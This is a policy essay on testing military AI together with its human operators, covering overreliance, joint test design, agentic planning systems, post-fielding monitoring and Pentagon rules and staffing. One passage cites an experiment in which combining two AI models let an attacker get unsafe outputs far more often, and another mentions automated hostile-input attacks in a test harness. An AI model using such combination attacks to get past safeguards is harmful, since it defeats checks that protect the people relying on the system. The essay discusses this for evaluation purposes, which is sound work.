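Many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's mistakes. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write that testers generally do not check whether people correct these mistakes, and often ignore the chance that people will overrule the machine when it is right. They want "the system" under test to include everyone whose actions affect its performance. Their paper summarises a conference session in Seoul on responsible military AI, so it offers expert opinion and no new data.

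They point out that an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time can be less reliable in use than one that is right 90 per cent of the time, if operators struggle to correct the first one's mistakes. In an invented example, operators of the 95 per cent AI catch one in five of its mistakes and wrongly reject 4 per cent of its correct labels, so they make about 92 right decisions in 100. Operators of the 90 per cent AI catch seven in ten of its mistakes and wrongly reject only 1 per cent of its correct labels, so they make about 96 right decisions in 100, but a buyer who compared only the accuracy of the two AIs would choose the other one.

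ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* (2021), a workshop report from a University of Maryland security research laboratory, made this argument before the Seoul session. It proposes that testers ask whether a tool is useful, whether it is usable and whether operators use it appropriately. The last question covers operators who ignore good advice and those who rely on bad advice. The report recommends writing such qualities into requirements from the start, matching test conditions to conditions of use, and testing for as long as the system is in service. It acknowledges that many of these qualities still lack clear definitions, and it sets no values for them.

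Neither document solves the shortage of people for tests. ARLIS suggested using "digital twins" of operators, which are computer models of how people decide. These could run through many more cases than people can, but ARLIS said they should never completely replace real operators. Helmer and colleagues would also like to use such models, but judged in 2024 that nobody could yet do so in a validated way. They also knew of no demonstrated method for estimating the risk that remains when only a few people have taken part.

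People also disagree about what a joint test should record. More than half the participants in Seoul agreed that human-centred testing means testing AI with operators in the intended conditions, but more disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance. Only a fifth of the participants worked mainly in testing, so the results may not represent testers' views. Still, they suggest that a programme could include operators in a test and record only how the AI performed.

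### Triangulation

The method in CDAO's human-systems framework is called triangulation. Testers record one person's behaviour, survey answers and interview for a single mission, then link them to its outcome. This lets testers investigate contradictions that would disappear in a group average.

Suppose an operator accepts six of ten wrong "hostile" labels from the fictional vehicle aid but rates her trust in it at 3 out of 7. Her behaviour suggests overtrust, but her rating suggests the opposite. In the interview, she explains that she doubted the labels but the unit that fires at the vehicles wanted an answer every 20 seconds, so she needs a slower pace rather than more lessons about the aid's weaknesses.

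The mission outcome shows which of her mistakes mattered. Perhaps four of the six vehicles were out of firing range, while the other two belonged to a friendly convoy. A count of accepted labels would give all six mistakes equal weight.

Testers should finish the survey and interview before they reveal the results, because an operator who has just learned that she attacked a friendly convoy may remember more doubt than she felt. Even with this precaution, people cannot always explain their own decisions.

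Triangulation also needs a rule for cases where the sources conflict. It makes sense to base the pass or fail decision on behaviour and mission outcomes, and to use surveys and interviews to find out why a crew failed. If high trust scores could offset bad decisions, contractors would again benefit from persuading operators to trust the system.

### A joint test, step by step

A joint test of the vehicle aid would start with an official setting limits on harm, such as how many harmless vehicles crews may refer for attack and how many hostile ones they may miss. Before any crew uses the aid, testers would film vehicles whose identity they know, in open terrain and in forest. They would then run the aid on all the footage to measure how reliable it is in each condition.

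Each crew then reviews some of the footage with the aid and some without it. Half the crews start with the aid, so that practice and tiredness do not favour either arrangement. No crew sees a clip twice, and another crew sees without the aid the clips that one crew sees with it, so neither arrangement gets the easier ones.

During the joint runs, crews can reject any label, and on some missions they can switch the aid off. In a separate set of runs, which should not count towards the pass mark, they record their own judgement before they see the label.

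If crews responded to advice as the civilians in Berger and colleagues' datasets did, they would label this share of vehicles correctly:

| | Open terrain | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 70% | 70% |
| Aid alone | 90% | 60% |
| Crew with aid | 78% | 70.5% |

The middle row shows that crews failed to use most of what the aid could have added. A tester who compared only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that the aid is a success in open terrain. In forest, the aid adds almost nothing and still takes up the crew's attention.

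These figures do not justify removing the crew in open terrain, because they count all errors equally. The crew may be catching false "hostile" labels, which do the most harm. Testers therefore need to check all three arrangements against the official's limits as well as compare their accuracy.

Having each crew work both ways also requires fewer people. If crews' two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 crews are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, compared with 128 crews split between two groups.

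After a training course, crews repeat the joint missions with new footage. Some improvement will come from practice alone, so a second group should use the aid for the same number of hours without taking the course. After an update that matters to crews, some experienced crews should switch to the new version while others stay on the old one. If both groups get worse, the update is probably not the cause. Testing the new version with crews who have never used the aid would show whether it is hard to use or only hard for people used to the old version.

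### A simulated minefield

Singh and Szajnfarber used a computer simulation to compare human-only, AI-only and joint arrangements in a military task. A drone films the road ahead of an uncrewed ground vehicle. A person or an AI judges whether the road is clear of mines, and one of them chooses the route. This repeats until the vehicle reaches its destination. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, as its performance varies greatly with the terrain.

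In one joint arrangement, the person and the AI each took the terrain that suited them. In another, the AI passed cases to the person when its confidence fell below a fixed level. In a third, the person judged the road and the AI overruled them only if it was more confident by a margin of 10 per cent. The researchers varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines and how confident the person and the AI were. They measured travel time, path length, mines hit and both kinds of classification error.

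The arrangement and the environment each had a statistically significant effect, as did their interaction, meaning the effect of an arrangement depended on the environment. Joint results did not always fall between the human-only and AI-only results, so a tester could not have estimated them by averaging the two. Even enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others.

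This is a good argument for testing the joint arrangement directly, but it is little help in estimating how much a ministry would gain. The study's summary of findings lists which effects were significant but not how large they were, and the people in the experiment were simulated too. In the arrangement where a person has to approve the AI's judgement, trust is a rule in the program. The confidence the simulated person requires from the AI falls after each correct decision and rises by 20 per cent when the vehicle hits a mine.

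That rule is plausible, but a real operator who has seen a vehicle blown up might take much longer to forgive the AI, or might blame the drone's camera. If so, a different arrangement could perform best. To make simulated operators credible, researchers would need data on how soldiers' trust and reliance change after a failure.

The best evidence from real people in this area is civilian. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, changing only how people worked with the same AI could make them more accurate overall but less accurate when the AI was wrong.

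### Would good joint performance be enough?

If crews stay within the official's limits in every condition they will meet, a low trust score is no reason to reject the system. The ministry wants crews to do the job safely, and they can do that while being wary of the system, so the decision does not need a separate pass mark for trust.

Few tests cover every condition, though, and crews with the same score can have very different habits. If an aid labels 95 of 100 cases correctly, a crew that accepts every label gets 95 right. A second crew that rejects three of the five wrong labels and 3 per cent of the correct ones also gets about 95 right. With the same habits in forest, where the aid is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the first crew would get 60 right and the second about 82.

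Overreliance rates would distinguish these crews, because the first accepts all the wrong labels and the second accepts 40 per cent of them. But when the aid makes only five mistakes in 100 cases, testers need many cases to estimate those rates. Asking about trust might give an earlier warning. After the missions in open terrain, testers could ask each crew how many labels in 100 it expects to be wrong over forest. A crew that says five, when the true figure is 40, has a false belief that could lead it to accept too many wrong labels.

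Crews' forecasts may not predict how much they rely on the AI, since TOAST scores did not predict reliance in Porter and Fealing's experiment. A joint test could check this with little effort by comparing the forecasts with the number of wrong labels crews later accept in forest. If the forecasts predict reliance, testers can use them to quickly find crews that need more training before moving to unfamiliar terrain. Otherwise, the programme can stop asking crews for forecasts.

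Trust data can also help explain why people avoid a system that works. ARLIS describes several attempts by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to automate the planning of air operations. The programme that runs the Air Force's operations centres never adopted the tools, reportedly in part because operators did not understand or trust the plans. ARLIS calls this evidence anecdotal, but a joint test in which planners had to use the tools could have produced good plans without revealing that planners would later abandon the tools.

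The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as separate subjects for testing. Separating them is useful as long as programmes do not treat a good result on one as a substitute for the other. For a fielding decision, joint performance should carry more weight than calibrated trust, since it shows what happens on the mission.

### Mystic Depot

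In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a testing system called Mystic Depot, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). Companies had 13 days to respond.

An evaluation harness is software that connects to an AI model, sets it tasks and scores the results. The government wanted a harness that several programmes could share and that would work with any company's AI on classified and unclassified networks. It also had to simulate poor communications and automatically attack the AI with hostile inputs. Experts would use it to assess "human workload, usability, and mission performance" with people alone, AI alone and both together.

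The request also covered benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which the harness would score AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the benchmarks had to be valid, reliable, hard to game and able to distinguish different levels of performance. Companies also had to explain how they would break a mission into measurable tasks and set fair baselines, using openly available models. Peck reports that decision makers had to be able to understand the results and act on them.

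This comes closer to a joint test than anything in the Pentagon's binding rules. It also calls for validity and reliability, which the operational testing manual does not ask of its check on user confidence. But the published descriptions mention neither trust nor how often operators accept wrong advice. A harness that reported only workload, usability and mission performance could not distinguish the two crews that each got about 95 cases right.

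It is also unclear who would take part in the human tests. The reports mention "subject matter experts", who may judge a system well but could be better than ordinary crews at catching its mistakes. Joint runs would take days of soldiers' time, so the Pentagon would probably have to reserve them for models that are close to being fielded or behave very differently from the previous version.

It is unclear whether the Defense Innovation Unit has since awarded a contract or whether anyone has built the harness. There is little dispute that it is needed. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also calls for the Pentagon to lead its own testing, continue it after purchase and develop measures for teams of people and AI.

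### When the AI plans and acts over many steps

An AI agent receives an objective and works out the steps itself. It may search databases, operate other software, delegate work to other agents and remember its earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing tests suit such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials sample a stable process. They argue that agents weaken all eight. They ran no experiments, so they can show where a test might mislead but not how often.

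With an agent, a tester has to judge a whole sequence of actions. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 67 per cent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because each step affects the next.

A plan can also contain one dangerous step among many sensible ones. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, is routine. The second protects the main attacking force, and moving it an hour before the attack would leave that force exposed. A tester who treated both moves as "reassigning a unit" might check only the first. In a joint test, crews should therefore review plans that contain such a step, and testers should count how many crews find it, because counting approved plans would not show whether anyone had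 read them.

Crews may also receive different advice on the same problem, because an agent can produce different plans from identical inputs. If one crew performs better than another, it may have had an easier plan to check. Testers can avoid this by recording an agent's run, including the data it retrieved, and showing the recording to several crews. This works until a crew intervenes, because the recording cannot show how the agent would have responded. Testers can therefore use recordings to test whether crews notice a problem, but they need live runs to test whether crews can fix it.

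An agent's memory also makes joint testing harder. An agent that tracks ships for a naval task group may pass its picture from one watch to the next with its guesses mixed in among the sightings, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. What the agent remembers may also have changed its behaviour since the test. A rule that requires retesting after software updates would miss this change because the software version is the same. Testers could compare crews who use a freshly started agent with crews who inherit one that has run for weeks.

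Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so testing the parts of a system is no substitute for testing the whole. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, although each model produced such outputs less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The models were not part of a military system.

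An agent's pace can overwhelm the person who supervises it. Say an officer needs 90 seconds to check a recommendation and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes in those she checks. At 40 recommendations an hour, she can check them all and accepts 10 per cent of the mistakes. At 80 an hour, she can check only half, and if she approves the rest unread, she accepts 55 per cent of the mistakes, though her trust in the agent may not have changed. A joint test at a comfortable pace would miss this. A test without failures would miss it too, because research that Richard and colleagues cite found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when it fails.

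They conclude that the documented evidence does not support broad claims about an agent's behaviour, but that narrower claims could become supportable as test methods mature. A programme might limit an agent to one planning task, block certain actions unless a commander has authorised them, and measure how much its results vary between runs. It could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, run it on a sample of live inputs, and measure how far the fielded agent has diverged from it.

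All these methods test the agent. Richard and colleagues leave the testing of human supervision out of their assessment, partly because nobody can calibrate how much an operator relies on a system without a defined baseline for its performance. When an agent's behaviour keeps changing, joint testing of operator and agent will have to begin with narrow roles where such a baseline exists.

### Monitoring trust after fielding

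Crews' trust will keep changing after the last test. Helmer and colleagues want testing repeated whenever the context of use changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of operations. They also note that established methods such as eye tracking and self-reports need adapting before testers can use them to monitor systems in service. ARLIS favours logging how people use the software, which does not interrupt them.

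It may be most useful to log how often operators reject the system's recommendations, and why. Richard and colleagues warn that approval rates rise both when a system gets better and when approval becomes routine, so the approval rate alone cannot show which has happened.

Testers can separate the two by having independent reviewers check a random sample of the recommendations. Suppose the reviewers find that 6 per cent were wrong, and operators rejected 2 per cent of all recommendations. Even if every rejection was justified, operators caught at most a third of the mistakes, so their overreliance rate is at least two-thirds. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *r* is the smaller share that operators reject, the overreliance rate is at least 1 − *r*/*e*.

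This gives only a minimum for overreliance, because operators who also rejected some correct recommendations caught even fewer of the mistakes. When operators reject more recommendations than the system gets wrong, the formula can't measure overreliance, and reviewers have to look at the individual decisions. Reviewers will also need sources that the operator did not have, such as later reconnaissance, and for some decisions no such source will exist.

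Short surveys can help testers interpret a change. If rejections fall and operators say they now trust the system more, the cause may be complacency or real improvement, and the sample of checked recommendations can help testers tell which. If rejections fall while trust stays low, operators may have run out of time. Crews will answer more candidly if commanders do not use the answers to discipline them.

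A unit can insert false recommendations during exercises to see who catches them, though doing so in live operations would be dangerous. The results could determine how long an approval lasts. Richard and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which test evidence expires. For the vehicle aid, one condition could be a rejection rate below half the audited error rate, which would mean that crews were accepting more than half of its mistakes.

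## Who could adopt a standard, and what stands in the way?

Several American institutions have the authority to make a trust measure compulsory, but they have no agreed measure to adopt and few people to develop one. The Pentagon's current AI strategy also treats testing as a possible obstacle to speed. Since January 2026, a Barrier Removal Board has been able to waive any Pentagon requirement that does not come from statute, so it could waive a trust measure unless a statute required it.

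### Routes to a requirement

| Who | Instrument | Whom it binds | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering office | DoD instruction | The whole department | Yes |
| DOT&E (operational testing) | Amendment to DoD Manual 5000.101 | Programmes covered by the manual | Yes |
| CDAO (the AI office) | Methods and best practices | Nobody directly | Nothing to waive |
| Armed services | Service regulation, or the requirement for one system | Their own programmes | Yes |
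| Contracting officials | Clause, or a military standard cited in the contract | The company | It could waive the duty to include it |
| Congress | Statute | The whole department | No |

DOT&E could adopt a standard with the fewest changes. It already instructs testers, in its manual, to evaluate whether users have confidence in a system, and it could replace that phrase with a measure, such as the share of wrong advice that crews accept.

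The research and engineering office is best placed to write a trust standard. It could act earlier in a system's life, when the design can still change. It publishes the guidebooks on developmental testing and sponsored CaTE, the trust measurement centre. In August 2025 it also took over CDAO, which had reported to the deputy defence secretary. But Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* places a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the same office. That team appears to have the board's powers, so it could waive the standard.

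CDAO's authority has been less clear. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that its founding directive was still in draft in June 2024 and that others in the department lacked a clear definition of its role. The directive is now in place and gives CDAO the main policy oversight of AI. Some analysts warned that moving the office under research and engineering would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let it work faster and concentrate on delivering AI. Both could be true, since CDAO could deliver software faster while doing less to set standards for it.

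An armed service could start by writing a limit on overreliance into the requirement for a single system. The Navy's response to an earlier audit suggests that it might resist a general rule. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that auditors made 13 recommendations on weapons testing and that the department rejected only one, which would have required the Navy to formalise continuing input from end users in its test plans. The Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators.

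Only Congress can create a requirement that the board cannot waive. The board could presumably waive the manual's check on user confidence, but not the legal definition of operational testing, which calls for typical users. A statute is a poor place to set the limit itself, because the limit will differ between systems, but it could require each programme to set one and report its results. The manual would then define the calculation, and each system's own requirement would specify the limit.

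Senator Jack Reed has called for Congress to provide "standards, and rules of the road" for military AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). His call is for guardrails in general and does not propose a way to measure trust.

Britain has a simpler route on paper, because the Ministry of Defence could add a measure to JSP 936, which already binds its organisations.

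### Why another guidebook would not be enough

A rule affects a programme only if it changes a document the programme has to write or a decision somebody has to make. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's AI guidance does this in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. A programme on this pathway first writes plans, including an acquisition strategy and a test strategy, then builds, tests and releases the software in short cycles.

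Lugo and Davis followed two invented programmes through the planning phase. One was an AI that combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional flight planner, which let them separate gaps in AI guidance from gaps that affect all software. They took each programme through five stages of work, such as designing tests and setting limits on human oversight, and rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

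They found the pathway a workable basis for testing AI and releasing it in stages. It gave weaker guidance, or none, on managing training data, tracing versions of a model, deciding when to retrain it and handling declines in its performance. Controls on human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents, so each programme office had to interpret them itself. In one of their examples, the rules required the targeting programme to protect its data and negotiate rights to them, but set no standard for how accurately people had to label the data.

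These ratings are the researchers' own judgements about documents, so they cannot show how real programmes behave. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier. The researchers' list of principal documents omits DoD Manual 5000.101, so the study may understate the binding rules on testing. However, they compiled the list from official repositories, and a programme office that did the same could miss the manual too.

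A trust measure published in another guidebook would be supplementary. To affect what a programme does, it would need to be in the test strategy, which would have to state what counts as wrong advice, how many crews will take part and what limit they must meet. Lugo and Davis recommend creating an AI branch of the pathway and changing the pathway's required documents. Either change could allow the measure to be included.

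GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report on federal agencies, describes cases in which companies brought AI to an agency that had set no specific AI requirements. In such purchases, a limit on overreliance would have to go into the contract or the decision to field the system.

### The Accountability Office's review

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, shows that the Pentagon has applied its existing AI principles unevenly. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the armed services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

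In four of the ten cases, respondents said that no project requirements matched the department's responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). "Warfighter trust" is one of those tenets, so by their account these four projects had no trust requirement for a tester to check. The other six may also have lacked one, since their requirements may have matched other tenets. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Without monitoring, programme staff would not notice that crews had begun to approve everything.

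GAO warned that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The survey ran from June to August 2025, so the new AI strategy of January 2026 cannot have caused these gaps.

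Czyz gave a simpler reason why programmes might not follow the tenets: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The department had signalled that programmes should apply them but had not issued an instruction.

The Pentagon has few people to help programmes adopt a standard. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The services and agencies apply the tenets themselves, so the division does not have to vet every system. But GAO was told that the division's job included building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and three people can do little of that while also developing a new measure. If each of them reviewed one of the 378 AI uses a week, covering them all once would take nearly two and a half years.

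The council that the services and agencies use to share such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four of these organisations had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

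A trust measure would also need companies' cooperation. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the full GAO report, says the Air Force complained that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency. Testers don't need to see inside a model to count how many of its wrong answers crews accept. But without that access, they would struggle to find the conditions in which the model is likely to fail, which would make it hard to choose test cases for crews.

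### Cuts to operational testing

The operational test office, DOT&E, has also lost people. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to do it. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

The August 2026 article that gives these figures argues for more testing capacity, but it does not establish that the smaller staff caused the shorter list. Whatever the cause, a programme that has left the list no longer needs DOT&E's approval for exceptions to DoD Manual 5000.101, so it could weaken its evaluation of how people and the system work together without asking the office that wrote the rule.

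The cuts may also delay the manual's planned extension to generative AI, because developing and trying out the test procedures requires staff. War on the Rocks says the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. It adds that the Responsible AI Division began building clearer test processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

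### The pressure for speed

Hegseth issued the AI strategy memorandum "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight lists its requirements for programmes in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Future purchases must allow the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, as a "primary procurement criterion". CDAO must measure how fast priority projects deploy AI and report the figures every month. The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation.

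The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Its existence can affect a programme even if it waives nothing. A manager whose speed is reported every month has a reason to ask for a waiver from a joint test, and there is no comparable figure for crews' overreliance to discourage the request.

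A programme could meet the 30-day target and still test with operators. It would have no time to recruit crews, film vehicles and write scenarios after each release, but it could keep a standing group of crews and prepare the footage and scenarios in advance. Running each new model on stored cases first would show whether it also needed testing with crews.

The strategy offers one opening for this. GAO reports that it directs the department to use metrics for how new AI affects the mission, and comparing crews with and without the AI would provide such a metric. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security offers another opening. War on the Rocks says it called for standardised testing methods and made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide that assurance and directed no money to it.

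### How "unbiased AI" reached contracts

The Pentagon can quickly start requiring a particular property of AI in its contracts when the White House wants it to. President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to do so. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes in detail.

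Contractors may have to document their models and give users a way to report outputs that break the two principles. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation. The provisions are meant to be material terms of the contract, so the department can act if a contractor fails to correct a problem. Compliance with the underlying policy is mandatory, but contracting officials can adjust the wording to suit the complexity and risk of each purchase.

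MeriTalk mentions no test, score or threshold for neutrality. Officials may ask a vendor about its evaluations, but the process MeriTalk describes relies on documents and complaints. Two officials could interpret the same answer differently, and terms could vary between contracts. So contracts came to include neutrality even though it had no tested measure, and including it did not produce one.

Complaints would work less well for operators' trust. A user can point to one false or slanted answer, but overreliance appears only across many decisions. If crews accept 24 of an aid's 40 wrong labels, a complaint about any one label would concern the aid's accuracy, and nobody could tell from that label whether the crew had been careless, overloaded or unlucky.

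A contract could already require things the company controls, such as a log of each recommendation and the operator's response, access for government testers, and a clear mark on doubtful outputs. The "truth-seeking" principle, under which models should acknowledge uncertainty, comes close to the last requirement, but testers would have to check that a model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong.

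### Who decides what is trustworthy?

Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that the Pentagon has to choose whose definition of "trustworthy" comes first, and that it should choose the operators'. Engineers would emphasise technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering, and lawyers and officials would emphasise explainability and human control. Operators would judge a system by whether it is reliable, easy to use and robust in the field, and the measure of success would be how widely they adopt it.

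He proposes that Congress require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use. CDAO would again report directly to the top of the department, this time to the defence secretary. It would resolve conflicts between the definitions and could hold back a programme that lacked operators' confidence.

Plummer is right that operators notice problems that laboratory tests miss. He says programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators, and gives the example of radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Several of his questions would make good tests, including whether the AI works on a poor network, whether it reduces mental effort and whether it fails gracefully.

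Adoption and confidence cannot be the deciding standard, because the Patriot crews of 2003 had plenty of both. Combining the three definitions would not solve the problem either. Suppose the fictional vehicle aid is right 90 per cent of the time and resists tampering, crews like it, and a person approves every target. Engineers, operators and lawyers could all be satisfied even if the crew approved every wrong "hostile" label.

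Plummer's case would be much stronger with evidence that operators make better decisions with the systems they choose to use, including when the AI is wrong. Porter and Fealing's experiment gives no reason to assume that they do. Congress could keep his formal assessment and also have crews show that they use the system well, in missions and conditions that operators help choose.

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A premature standard could keep a useful system from troops or commit programmes to a poor measure. Delay is also a problem. War on the Rocks, which supports more testing, calls the removal of many barriers overdue and says that one security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months.

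That example concerns network security, however, so it offers little evidence of how long a trust test would take or whether it would be worth the time. The vehicle aid illustrates the calculation that advocates of speed would have to make. In open terrain it raises crews' accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, so if they label 10,000 vehicles a month, a month's delay means 800 fewer correct labels. Suppose the test leads to a better display that raises accuracy to 82 per cent. The extra 400 correct labels a month would make up for the delay after two months of use. If a new model replaces the old one every month, the better display can make up for the delay only if it also works with the next model.

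The sum counts all errors equally, but a single wrong "hostile" label could matter more than hundreds of correct ones. It also assumes that testing holds the system back. The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to War on the Rocks, even though the board could by then waive test requirements. The article lists shortages of staff, computing power and data among the causes.

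War on the Rocks also argues that rushing is self-defeating, because if nobody has found out how a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will bypass it in the field. ARLIS's account of air planners who never adopted DARPA's tools offers some anecdotal support. The War on the Rocks article also warns that fluent recommendations can make operators too deferential. Both problems could occur, in different crews or in the same crew before and after a bad failure, but they need different remedies.

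The article's main example is Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day American campaign. US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through a targeting platform called Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That figure shows heavy use but little about trust, because many people presumably shared the work of checking the targets, and staff may have had orders to use the system.

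The latest public test data on Maven are from 2024, when it identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Neither figure measures analysts working with Maven, so the data cannot show whether analysts caught its mistakes. To support the claim about mistrust, researchers would need to show that people use a model less when they receive it without test results, and that they bypass it even when its advice is good.

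The Pentagon could examine all three positions by staggering the release of a new model on GenAI.mil. According to GovCIO Media, the platform is meant to offer generative AI to the department's three million personnel, so a trial there would not face the shortage of soldiers that limits weapons tests. Randomly chosen offices would get the model at once. The rest would get it four weeks later, with the results of a joint test and a short course on its weaknesses. Researchers would record how often people chose to use the model, how much of its wrong advice they accepted and how well they did their work.

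If Hegseth is right, the early offices should gain more in those four weeks than the others gain later from the test and the course. If War on the Rocks is right, use in the early offices should fall after the first unexplained failures. If Plummer is right, the offices that use the model most should make the best decisions with it. Office work is safer than targeting, so the results would not settle how missile crews behave. But the research and engineering office could probably run the trial without a new law.
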